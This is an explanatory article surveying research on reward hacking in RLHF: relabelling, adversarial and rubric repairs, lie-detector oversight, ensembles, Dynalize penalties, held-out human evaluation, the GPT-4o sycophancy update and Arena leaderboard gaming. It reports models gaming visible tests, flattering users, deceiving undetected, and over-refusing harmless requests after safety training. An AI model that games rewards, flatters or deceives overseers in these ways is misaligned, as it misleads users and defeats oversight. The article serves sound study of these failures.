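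Bharadwaj and colleagues edited one feature at a time. To correct a bias towards jargon, for example, they took pairs in which neither answer had much of it and asked GPT-4o to add jargon to the losing answer. The original winner should still win. They then fine-tuned reward models on the new pairs and measured miscalibration, the share of edited pairs on which a reward model's choice differed from that of most people. The average fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the results varied by feature:

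| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists and similar structure | +4.7 |

The two increases are real cases of the overcorrection in the worked example. Before the repair, the reward models chose structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. Adding pairs against these features pushed the models further from people's choices. Measuring each bias before correcting it would have revealed the risk. Miscalibration is measured against the majority's choice, so it can't detect a bias that most people share.

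Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, edited the substance of answers instead of their style. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash listed the qualities that mattered, such as accuracy, and rewrote an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. If a polished reply gives the tenant the correct answer, "two months", the model could change only the number, to "one month". The edited reply is certain to be worse, so no rater has to find the error. Pairs like this could correct even the inherited bias towards polish, but only if the developers have a correct answer to start from or a model that can recognise one.

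The researchers also reused these pairs with unrelated questions and labelled them as ties. Their best reward model reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for Liu and colleagues' method and 81.2% for ordinary training on the same data. The largest gains were in safety and reasoning. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the model did worse than the method with borrowed answers in three of six settings.

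Srivastava and colleagues also tested the repaired reward model under more optimisation pressure by using it for best-of-*n* sampling. With 4 answers, GPT-4 preferred the repaired model's choice 28% of the time and an ordinary reward model's 14% of the time, with ties in the rest. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. If we exclude ties, the repaired model won 67% of comparisons in both cases, so its advantage stayed the same. The researchers, however, treat the widening gap in the raw figures as a sign of robustness.

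### Repairing the policy as well

Repairing a reward model doesn't undo what the policy has already learned, so Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) repaired both in *ARES*, a study of harmful requests. Their adversary builds each request from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a supposed forensics expert asks for detailed steps for faking a video of someone's speech, to educate a jury about the risks. The adversary also writes one harmful and one safe answer to each request.

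The researchers then check whether an AI judge finds the policy's own answer harmful and whether the reward model overrates harmful answers. They first retrain the reward model on its mistakes, then use it to train the policy on the requests that had led to harmful answers. If they trained the policy first, the old reward model would continue to reward the behaviour they want to remove.

Liang and colleagues tried this on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With 4,000 generated examples, the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, rose from 75% to 95%. With 2,000 examples it rose to 91%, but training the policy on 3,000 examples against the unrepaired reward model raised it only to 86%. Repairing the reward model therefore seems to have helped a good deal.

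Before the repair, 63.5% of the adversary's attempts exposed a failure, and afterwards 4.3% did. Both searches used the same framework, so the drop is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. Liang and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover some known attacks, such as adding strings of optimised characters to a request.

The AI judge appears reliable for this task. Three security researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with all the "safe" ones and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. However, refusals are easy to recognise, and a judge may do worse at spotting subtle factual errors.

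Overcorrection was a risk here too. In one test, the repaired policy wrongly refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 7%. It refused 19% when trained without extra data on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

### Lowering suspect rewards instead

Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged and reduce the reward for answers that look like exploits. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two models against each other. A "hacker" tries to get high scores without detection, and an "auditor" learns to recognise its exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The researchers then train an ordinary policy on

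adjusted reward = reward × (auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

γ was 2 for sycophancy and length, and 3 for code. In a test on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers with high scores, the average rewards were almost the same, at 0.91 and 0.89, but the auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at 2, an answer with the average genuine values keeps a reward of 0.72, while one with the average exploitative values keeps 0.04. The formula works only with positive rewards, since shrinking a negative reward would raise it. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so developers have to convert them to a positive scale first.

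The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. For the "Retrained" column, Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on the hacker's outputs and did not use the auditor.

| | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Adv-RM | Retrained | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that gamed the visible tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
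| Programs that passed hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The auditor did best on every measure among the methods that used RLHF. But retraining on the same hacked outputs achieved 79% of the auditor's reduction in sycophancy, 85% of its reduction in length and 64% of its reduction in test gaming. Much of the benefit therefore came from finding the exploits. Beigi and colleagues regard retraining as a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, and they did not test whether more rounds would have closed the gap.

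The auditor also transfers only partly to new exploits. An auditor trained on sycophancy reduced answer length almost as much as one trained on length. But it reduced test gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%.

Lowering rewards still requires good labels. The auditor's examples of genuine answers are the preferred answers from the original data, which the researchers checked against a measure specific to each task. For the tenant's question, that would again mean checking the lease. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures caused by the preference data may need a different remedy.

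### Who supplies the better label?

Almost anyone can reject gibberish, but a confident wrong answer is harder to reject. Suppose the same hurried raters relabel the 24 padded answers in the worked example. They still prefer the longer answer about 62% of the time, so it wins 15 of the new pairs and loses 9. The weight becomes ln(77/47) = 0.49, the same as before.

People who take more time find more mistakes. Hosking and colleagues checked assertive answers more carefully than the crowdworkers had, and found more errors. Difficult pairs may need several experts, since individual lawyers in *JudgmentBench* often disagreed with the intended order.

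Adversarial search can make expert checking practical by reducing the number of pairs. If an expert needs half an hour per pair, checking 1,000 pairs takes 500 hours, while checking 100,000 takes 50,000 hours. But the search has to find the pairs that expose the reward model's mistakes, and Adv-RM tends to miss mistakes that both of its reward models share.

A critique written by a language model could also save time. If it cites clause 14 as requiring two months' notice, the rater needs to look up only that clause, which is possible even in two minutes. The rater still has to check the clause, because even a strong model's critique can be wrong.

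### Written rubrics

A rubric lets experts do the difficult work once. Someone who has read the lease can write the criterion "states that the notice period is two months", and a hurried rater or an AI judge can then apply it to any number of replies. If the only criteria are "explains the notice period" and "refers to the lease", the polished wrong reply will pass.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. An AI judge decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria the judge had newly credited and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected.

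| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the new credit that the weaker judge gave late in training was undeserved. The judge often accepted answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion, left out a required point or only mentioned the right topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

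The rubrics themselves caused a second problem, which a better judge did not solve. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models compared the policy's new answers with those it gave before training. They preferred the new answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the old answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

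The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while only about 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. A policy can therefore score higher by adding claims, even if some are false. The size of the decline is uncertain because language models also made the judgements without a rubric, and each policy was trained only once. Doctors' judgements would be a useful check.

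Two later methods are designed to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every training step. This should reduce how much reward the policy can gain by exploiting any single criterion, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

### Lie detectors

Developers with little expert time have to decide which answers need it most. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested a lie detector for this purpose. The detector is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer is deceptive. Answers it flags go to an expensive labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one.

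Each test question came with background information that included a sensitive fact. In one, an activist asks how her protest is going and, according to the background, her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. The model can answer truthfully by telling her about the leak, or deceive her by assuring her that all is well.

The researchers simulated both labellers. The cheap one preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and the expensive one preferred a flagged lie only 12% of the time. They trained reward models on the resulting labels, then trained policies against those reward models. With a detector set to catch 99% of the lies during labelling, 34% of the answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were still undetected lies after training, compared with 14% for the 405-billion-parameter version.

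The fewer false alarms the detector raises, the more expert time this saves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are lies and the detector catches 90 of them. If it also flags 3% of the truthful answers, the expert receives 117 answers, but if it flags 30%, the expert receives 360. The detector's false-alarm rate was below 3% for most models when its training data resembled the answers it had to judge. For Qwen models, the rate exceeded 30% when the detector was trained on a different dataset.

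Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried rejecting every flagged answer without consulting the expensive labeller. The resulting policies were about as honest, so a good detector may sometimes make the second label unnecessary. Because both labellers were simulated, the study can't show how well real experts would judge the flagged answers.

A lie detector is also unlikely to help with honest mistakes. If the chatbot tells the tenant "one month" because it misread clause 14, its activations may show no sign of deception, and the reply will go to the hurried rater as before.

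## Why do new exploits appear after the old ones are relabelled?

Relabelling corrects the mistakes that developers have found, but the policy then trains against a new reward model with its own mistakes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether retraining on known exploits stops the hacking.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks. In the first, the model wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored the reply. In the second, it wrote short stories, and a reward model trained on people's preferences between stories scored them. The researchers estimated real quality with two benchmarks that use AI judges. The counselling benchmark, MindEval, simulates conversations with 50 patients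 and rates the counsellor from 1 to 6. The story benchmark uses a scale from 0 to 100.

In both tasks, the reward rose throughout training while the benchmark score first rose and then fell. The counselling score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the story score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

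A single reply that begins with "Okay" does no harm, but a reward model that scores replies one at a time can't detect that most of the others begin the same way. Baldo and colleagues therefore also had the policy write up to four replies in a row to a simulated patient, so that the reward model could detect the repetition. The benchmark score still fell as the reward rose.

About half of the decline in the counselling score came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers whether the wording is natural and not formulaic. Scores on the other four also fell, by 0.12 to 0.25 points. In one example, a patient said that he had met his wife after her dentist's appointment and that they had eaten ice cream. The trained model misread this as the story of how the couple first met and asked, "What was she like on that first date?"

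### Retraining on the exploits

A language model had listed 20 habits that the counselling reward model seemed to overrate, such as asking several questions at once or explaining the science behind an exercise without being asked. Baldo and colleagues used the list to build about 15,000 new pairs of replies, each pair answering the same prompt. The losing reply showed at least one of the habits, while the winning reply showed none and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model. The researchers added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

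The reward model's accuracy on the test set rose from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a policy was trained against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing.

At least six of the 15 habits on Baldo and colleagues' list of the new reward model's exploits closely match habits on their list for the old one, and "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both under the same name. This overlap suggests a more mixed result than their description of the new exploits as mostly different. Some habits may have reappeared because the new pairs didn't isolate them clearly enough. If the losing reply asks three questions and is also longer, for example, a reward model can fit the label by penalising length without learning anything about questions.

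Some of the other habits are new, including one-word replies such as "Night." that end a conversation without warmth. Most of the habits on the first list were forms of padding, so the new pairs may have trained the reward model to score short replies too highly. This would be the same overcorrection as in the earlier worked example.

In this test, an AI judge rather than a person decided which replies showed a listed habit, and the old reward model helped to choose the winners. Any habit that the old reward model scored highly but the list left out was probably common among the winning replies, and the new labels would have reinforced it. The researchers also tried only one round. The result is good evidence against cheap, automatic relabelling, but much weaker evidence about relabelling by psychologists.

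Better labels and more rounds seem to help. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in which a large reward model replaced the raters, so every new label was correct by definition. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts and the large model compared the answers. After one round, the true reward collapsed when the policy moved far from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

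In that study, training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels, and restarting the policy from the original model worked better than continuing from the previous round's policy. Policies that had overoptimised badly often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. The models were very small by current standards (the policy had 410 million parameters), so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models.

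### Resisting one kind of search

The failed retraining seems to conflict with the work of Bukharin and colleagues, whose adversary could no longer fool their reward model after two rounds of repair. But that adversary misses faults that both of its reward models score too highly, and both would probably give a good score to a counsellor's reply that begins with "Okay".

An ordinary policy is trained only to get a high score, and it tends to find subtler faults than the adversary does. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the optimal length, it mostly wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. So even when the adversary no longer finds exploits, other searches may still find them. This fits their finding that ordinary training against the repaired reward model stayed stable for longer, but not indefinitely.

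Exploits found for one of the two Nemotron reward models did not work on the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak. Many of these weaknesses therefore seem to be accidents of how a particular model was trained. Retraining from scratch can remove some of them and create others, even if every new label is correct.

### What average accuracy leaves out

A test set measures a reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers, but training shifts the policy toward the answers with the highest scores, which may be very rare at first. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a quirk that the reward model overrates by 2 points. Each test pair has two answers, so about 0.2% of pairs contain the quirk, and ranking all of them wrongly would lower the reward model's accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. But under the formula for the ideal policy, with β at 0.25, training multiplies the odds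 of the quirk by e⁸, or about 3,000, which raises its share of the policy's answers from 0.1% to 75%.

A successful repair can be almost as hard to detect from accuracy as a failed one. Bukharin and colleagues' repair made training much more stable but raised the RewardBench score only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a reward model's accuracy correlates with the quality of the final answers. They built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then treated each as the true reward and the other nine as proxies for it. The correlation was 0.75 under best-of-*n* sampling and 0.61 under PPO, and proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Under PPO, the most informative test pairs were those whose better answer ranked near the top, presumably because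 PPO pushes the policy towards such answers.

Later studies disagree about how well a reward model's accuracy predicts results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict results under best-of-*n* sampling, but that results after RLHF also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same base model. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons. Their accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, and the correlation between accuracy and results after RLHF was only 0.37. A measure that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.95.

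*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark's answers can mislead when the policy writes very different ones. However, Wen, Lou and colleagues found no consistent benefit from taking the test answers from the model they were about to train. One possible reason is that the starting model rarely writes the answers that training will later favour.

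### Is a reward that nobody can hack possible?

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy would raise one and lower the other. Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, and considers all policies, including those that choose actions at random. In that setting, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically.

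The proof is simplest for policies that flip a weighted coin at the start to choose between two plans. If neither reward is constant and the pair is unhackable, some plan is best on both rewards and some plan is worst on both. Mixing these two plans gives every value in between. Suppose that on the true reward, a third policy scores the same as a mixture that picks the best plan 60% of the time, but on the proxy it scores the same as one that picks it 40% of the time. A 50% mixture then scores higher than the third policy on the proxy and lower on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair therefore needs the two percentages to match for every policy, which means both rewards rank policies the same way. A longer argument extends the result to policies that choose at random at every step.

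The household robot shows how strict this is. A score that counted the attic and the bedroom was safe as long as the robot always cleaned the same rooms. Now let it choose at random:

| Plan | Score | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| All three rooms on 40% of days, none on the others | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Only the bedroom, every day | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom, every day | 2 | 2 |

Switching from the first plan to the second raises the score and lowers the value, so the pair is hackable. But a robot that keeps improving its score will reach the third plan or clean all three rooms, which leaves the owner better off than at the start.

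The theorem therefore doesn't show that training will do harm, how large the loss would be, or how likely training is to produce the bad change. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Limited optimisation can still help, as it did in the counselling task before the peak. If developers consider only a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. The theorem describes an idealised case, because a neural network with a fixed number of weights can't represent every possible policy.

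Other definitions are more lenient. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses one by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the original policy. Such a proxy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the original policy.

The theorem implies that a reward model repaired by relabelling will almost certainly still rank some policies wrongly. Experiments are needed to find out how soon training reaches those policies.

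### Using several reward models

If each reward model has its own accidental weaknesses, combining several should help. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried two cautious ways to combine the scores, using either the lowest of the five or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. A larger reward model supplied the true reward, and they flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

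With best-of-*n* sampling, neither method overoptimised, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. With PPO, both reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced final performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human labels. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on test data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Ensembles that combined reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run. On a summarising task, the answers they chose beat the starting model's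 90% of the time, compared with 87% for single-run ensembles and 85% for a single reward model.

Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. About 8% of the answers in the chatbot training data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, however, the policy learned to write short summaries without numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

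In the tenant example, taking the lower of two reward models' scores eliminates the string of clause numbers, but the polished wrong reply then scores highest because both models overrate it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel, but the policy converges on whatever the members' shared bias favours.

### Writing penalties during training

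Baldo and colleagues' alternative, Dynalize, leaves the reward model as it is and looks for exploits while the policy is training. Every 5 steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 recent replies, two for each of 16 prompts, together with their scores. It looks for bad habits among the replies that scored above average for their prompt. It can add one habit at a time to a list of penalties, provided that it finds the habit under at least two prompts and the list doesn't already cover it. A smaller model then checks every reply against the list, and the policy trains on

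reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the reply

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one penalty of 0.5 cuts a reply's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to 38%. A habit that adds more than 0.5 to the score still raises the reply's chance of winning, even after the penalty. Dynalize drops a penalty from the list once no sampled reply triggers it.

In the counselling task, "Okay" spread as quickly as in ordinary training until a penalty covered it. Several rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates. At the end, replies showed on average fewer than two of the 20 listed habits, compared with more than four after ordinary training.

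| | Counselling, best | Counselling, last step | Stories, best | Stories, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize did better than ordinary training against the retrained reward model. Its best results also beat those of ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training at the right moment would not have done as well. But Dynalize's scores had also fallen from their peaks by the last step, which suggests that it slows the hacking without ending it.

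Dynalize avoids retraining the reward model and restarting the policy, but the smaller model has to check every reply, or about 100,000 over 200 steps. Dynalize also can't act until a habit is fairly common. If 1% of replies show a habit and they are spread evenly over the prompts, the chance that it appears in replies to at least two of the 16 sampled prompts is only about 4%. If 10% of replies show it, the chance is 84%. Wang and colleagues also warn that the policy and any evaluator that adapts during training may settle into a form of hacking that the evaluator doesn't detect.

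Language models also wrote the penalties, applied them and judged the results. GLM 5.2 was both writer and judge, and it played the patients in the counselling conversations. Two other models that judged the same conversations also scored Dynalize higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with GLM 5.2's 0.45. The researchers report no such check for the stories. The judges could agree because they share the same preferences, and about half of Dynalize's lead in counselling came from the criterion for natural, unformulaic wording, which is close to what the penalties target.

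Some of the penalised habits may not be faults. The list includes reassuring patients that they needn't do an exercise perfectly, and restating at length what a patient has said. The reward model learned from psychologists, who may have valued some of this in moderation. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated AI replies with a shared rubric. They don't report having psychologists compare the two policies' replies.

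## What can held-out human evaluations show?

Psychologists could have run a held-out human evaluation of Baldo and colleagues' two counselling policies by comparing the policies' replies, provided nobody used the results to train or choose a policy. Such a test can reveal mistakes that the reward model and the AI judges share. But people make mistakes too, so the test's value depends on what the raters can check and how often the developer consults them.

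### Choosing the raters and the questions

Suppose a developer has retrained the chatbot that answers tenants' questions and wants to know whether its answers have improved. The test should use new leases and questions, because the policy may have learned habits that work only on the training prompts. It should also use new raters, because the reward model has learned the original labellers' preferences, and their approval would partly show only that the policy has learned to satisfy those preferences.

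New raters who work in the same hurry as the original ones will miss the same kinds of errors. In an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, evaluators working under a time limit accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The new raters therefore need more time or expertise, such as half an hour per answer or a background in housing law.

Raters also need an "I don't know" option. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding one dramatically changed the pattern of answers. Without it, a rater who can't find the notice period has to pick a reply anyway, and may well pick the more polished one.

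Expectations can also distort ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflected what they expected more than how the models performed. Developers can guard against this by hiding which model wrote an answer. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) also hid its hypothesis and how each system had been trained. Its evaluators saw random codes instead of names and knew only that the study compared two conversational systems for psychiatric encounters. The researchers excluded anyone who had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous two years. However, only one evaluator scored each transcript, so the study couldn't measure how often evaluators agreed.

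### Measuring the panel's own mistakes

A developer can estimate how often the panel is wrong by mixing in answers already known to be correct or incorrect. The panel's approval rate then gives an estimate of the true share of correct answers:

share correct = (approval − acceptance of wrong answers) / (acceptance of correct answers − acceptance of wrong answers)

Here is an invented example in which training made wrong answers more convincing:

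| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Known correct answers accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Known wrong answers accepted | 40% | 65% |
| All answers accepted | 70% | 80% |
| Estimated share correct | 60% | 60% |

Approval rose by 10 points, but the chatbot is no more accurate than before. The developer can see this only if the known answers in the second test come from the retrained model. If the developer reuses the old model's clumsier mistakes, the panel will still reject 60% of them, and the formula will incorrectly give an increased accuracy of 80%.

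### How many comparisons are enough?

When two models win about equally often, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), where n is the number of comparisons. A margin of 5 percentage points requires about 385 comparisons, and a margin of 1 point requires about 9,600.

This assumes the comparisons are independent. If 11 raters make 35 comparisons each, one rater's fondness for lists can affect 35 results. Even a correlation of 0.05 between verdicts by the same rater reduces the 385 comparisons to the equivalent of 143, and the margin grows to about 8 points. More raters with fewer comparisons each would give a more precise result for the same amount of work.

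The margin covers only random error, not a bias that the whole panel shares.

Testing many checkpoints and picking the best one also tends to exaggerate its win rate. Suppose a developer compares each of 20 checkpoints with the old model 385 times, and all 20 are exactly as good as the old model. The standard error of each win rate is about 2.5 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors averages about 1.9 standard errors, so the best-looking checkpoint will appear to win nearly 55% of the time on average. A second panel that judged only this checkpoint would find a win rate of 50% on average.

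If the checkpoints really differ, choosing the one with the highest score also selects the one that pleases the panel most. This is best-of-*n* sampling applied to whole models, with the panel as the reward model. A panel that a developer consults every week therefore becomes a training signal, even if no algorithm trains on its verdicts. The developer can avoid this by using one panel to choose a version and keeping another for a single final test.

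### What people preferred as optimisation increased

Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves used a gold reward model instead of people. Two years earlier, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had measured people's preferences directly in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained language models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to write short summaries of Reddit posts. In one experiment, they trained several policies against the same early reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with the ones the posters had written.

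With light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more. With heavier optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

Ordinary labellers noticed the decline, so it must have come largely from flaws in the reward model. The experiment couldn't reveal a fault that the labellers shared. Stiennon and colleagues knew of this risk from earlier work on human feedback, which had produced summaries that labellers rated highly but researchers considered fairly poor. They therefore gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly compared their choices with the researchers'. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other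 (73%).

Human evaluation also showed that moderate optimisation improved the summaries. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate such summaries. Some of the improvement came from length. Adjusting for it reduced the preference for the optimised models by about 5 points, though people still chose the summaries from the largest of these models about 65% of the time.

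### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

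Several evaluations came before the release, and they gave different results:

| Evaluation | What it found |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | A change in tone and style, and behaviour that "felt" slightly off |
| Monitoring after release | Unacceptable behaviour, clear by Sunday 27 April |

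None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some experts sensed a problem but didn't call it sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite their vague concerns because the users in the A/B test had responded well. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a held-out evaluation in a narrow sense, because real users asked new questions. But its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of judgement that the new reward signal used. It could have caught behaviour that users disliked, but it was poorly suited to catching a flaw in the reward that came from users' own judgements.

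The experts instead judged the model against OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. Their testing was informal (OpenAI calls such tests "vibe checks"), and the company doesn't say how many testers had doubts. Even so, it was the only evaluation before release that indicated a problem.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests look good and the evidence isn't quantitative. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some models early.

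The sycophancy tests and the power to block a release address the failure directly. Early testing by volunteers may help less, because the volunteers could enjoy the flattery as much as the users in the A/B test did. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This may discourage flattery people soon tire of, but Uesato and colleagues' warning about assistants that reshape users' preferences still applies.

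### When developers aim for a public ranking

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena then uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores. By mid-2026, it had collected more than 82 million votes. The prompts are fresh and the voting is blind, so the ranking has some features of a good held-out evaluation. It loses much of its value as a held-out evaluation when developers use the votes to train or choose their models.

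Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard in April 2025, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released a different version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers in them were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

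The released version ranked 32nd, according to a post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta had labelled the first entry experimental and, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, replied that it tests many versions. The voters probably preferred the experimental model, but their votes were little evidence about the downloadable one.

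### How much does private testing help?

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 unreleased Meta models in anonymous testing on Chatbot Arena shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. A developer could test many versions and publish only the best one's score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much Chatbot Arena scores vary by chance by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the paper's criticism, because a developer who tests several versions and publishes only the highest score benefits from this noise.

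The size of the advantage is less clear. Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide, since their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much variation between versions the researchers assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

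A rough calculation supports the lower figure. If 50 equally good models each get 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of each score is about 6 Arena points, and the highest score will be about 14 points too high on average. With 1,000 votes each, it would be about 25 points too high. A 14-point lead corresponds to winning only 52% of comparisons.

Arena also argued that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. That is true of lucky scores, but a version that people prefer because it is longer or more flattering will keep its lead as the same public keeps voting. According to The Decoder, the site's operators consider it "a positive thing" if testing helps models fit the preferences of millions of people. Whether they are right depends on how well those preferences match what people need.

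Singh and colleagues also trained models on data from the site. When they raised the share of this data in the training set from zero to 70%, the win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge decides the winners on ArenaHard, so this experiment doesn't measure the effect on human votes. The result suggests that a model can get much better at one style of test without improving equally elsewhere.

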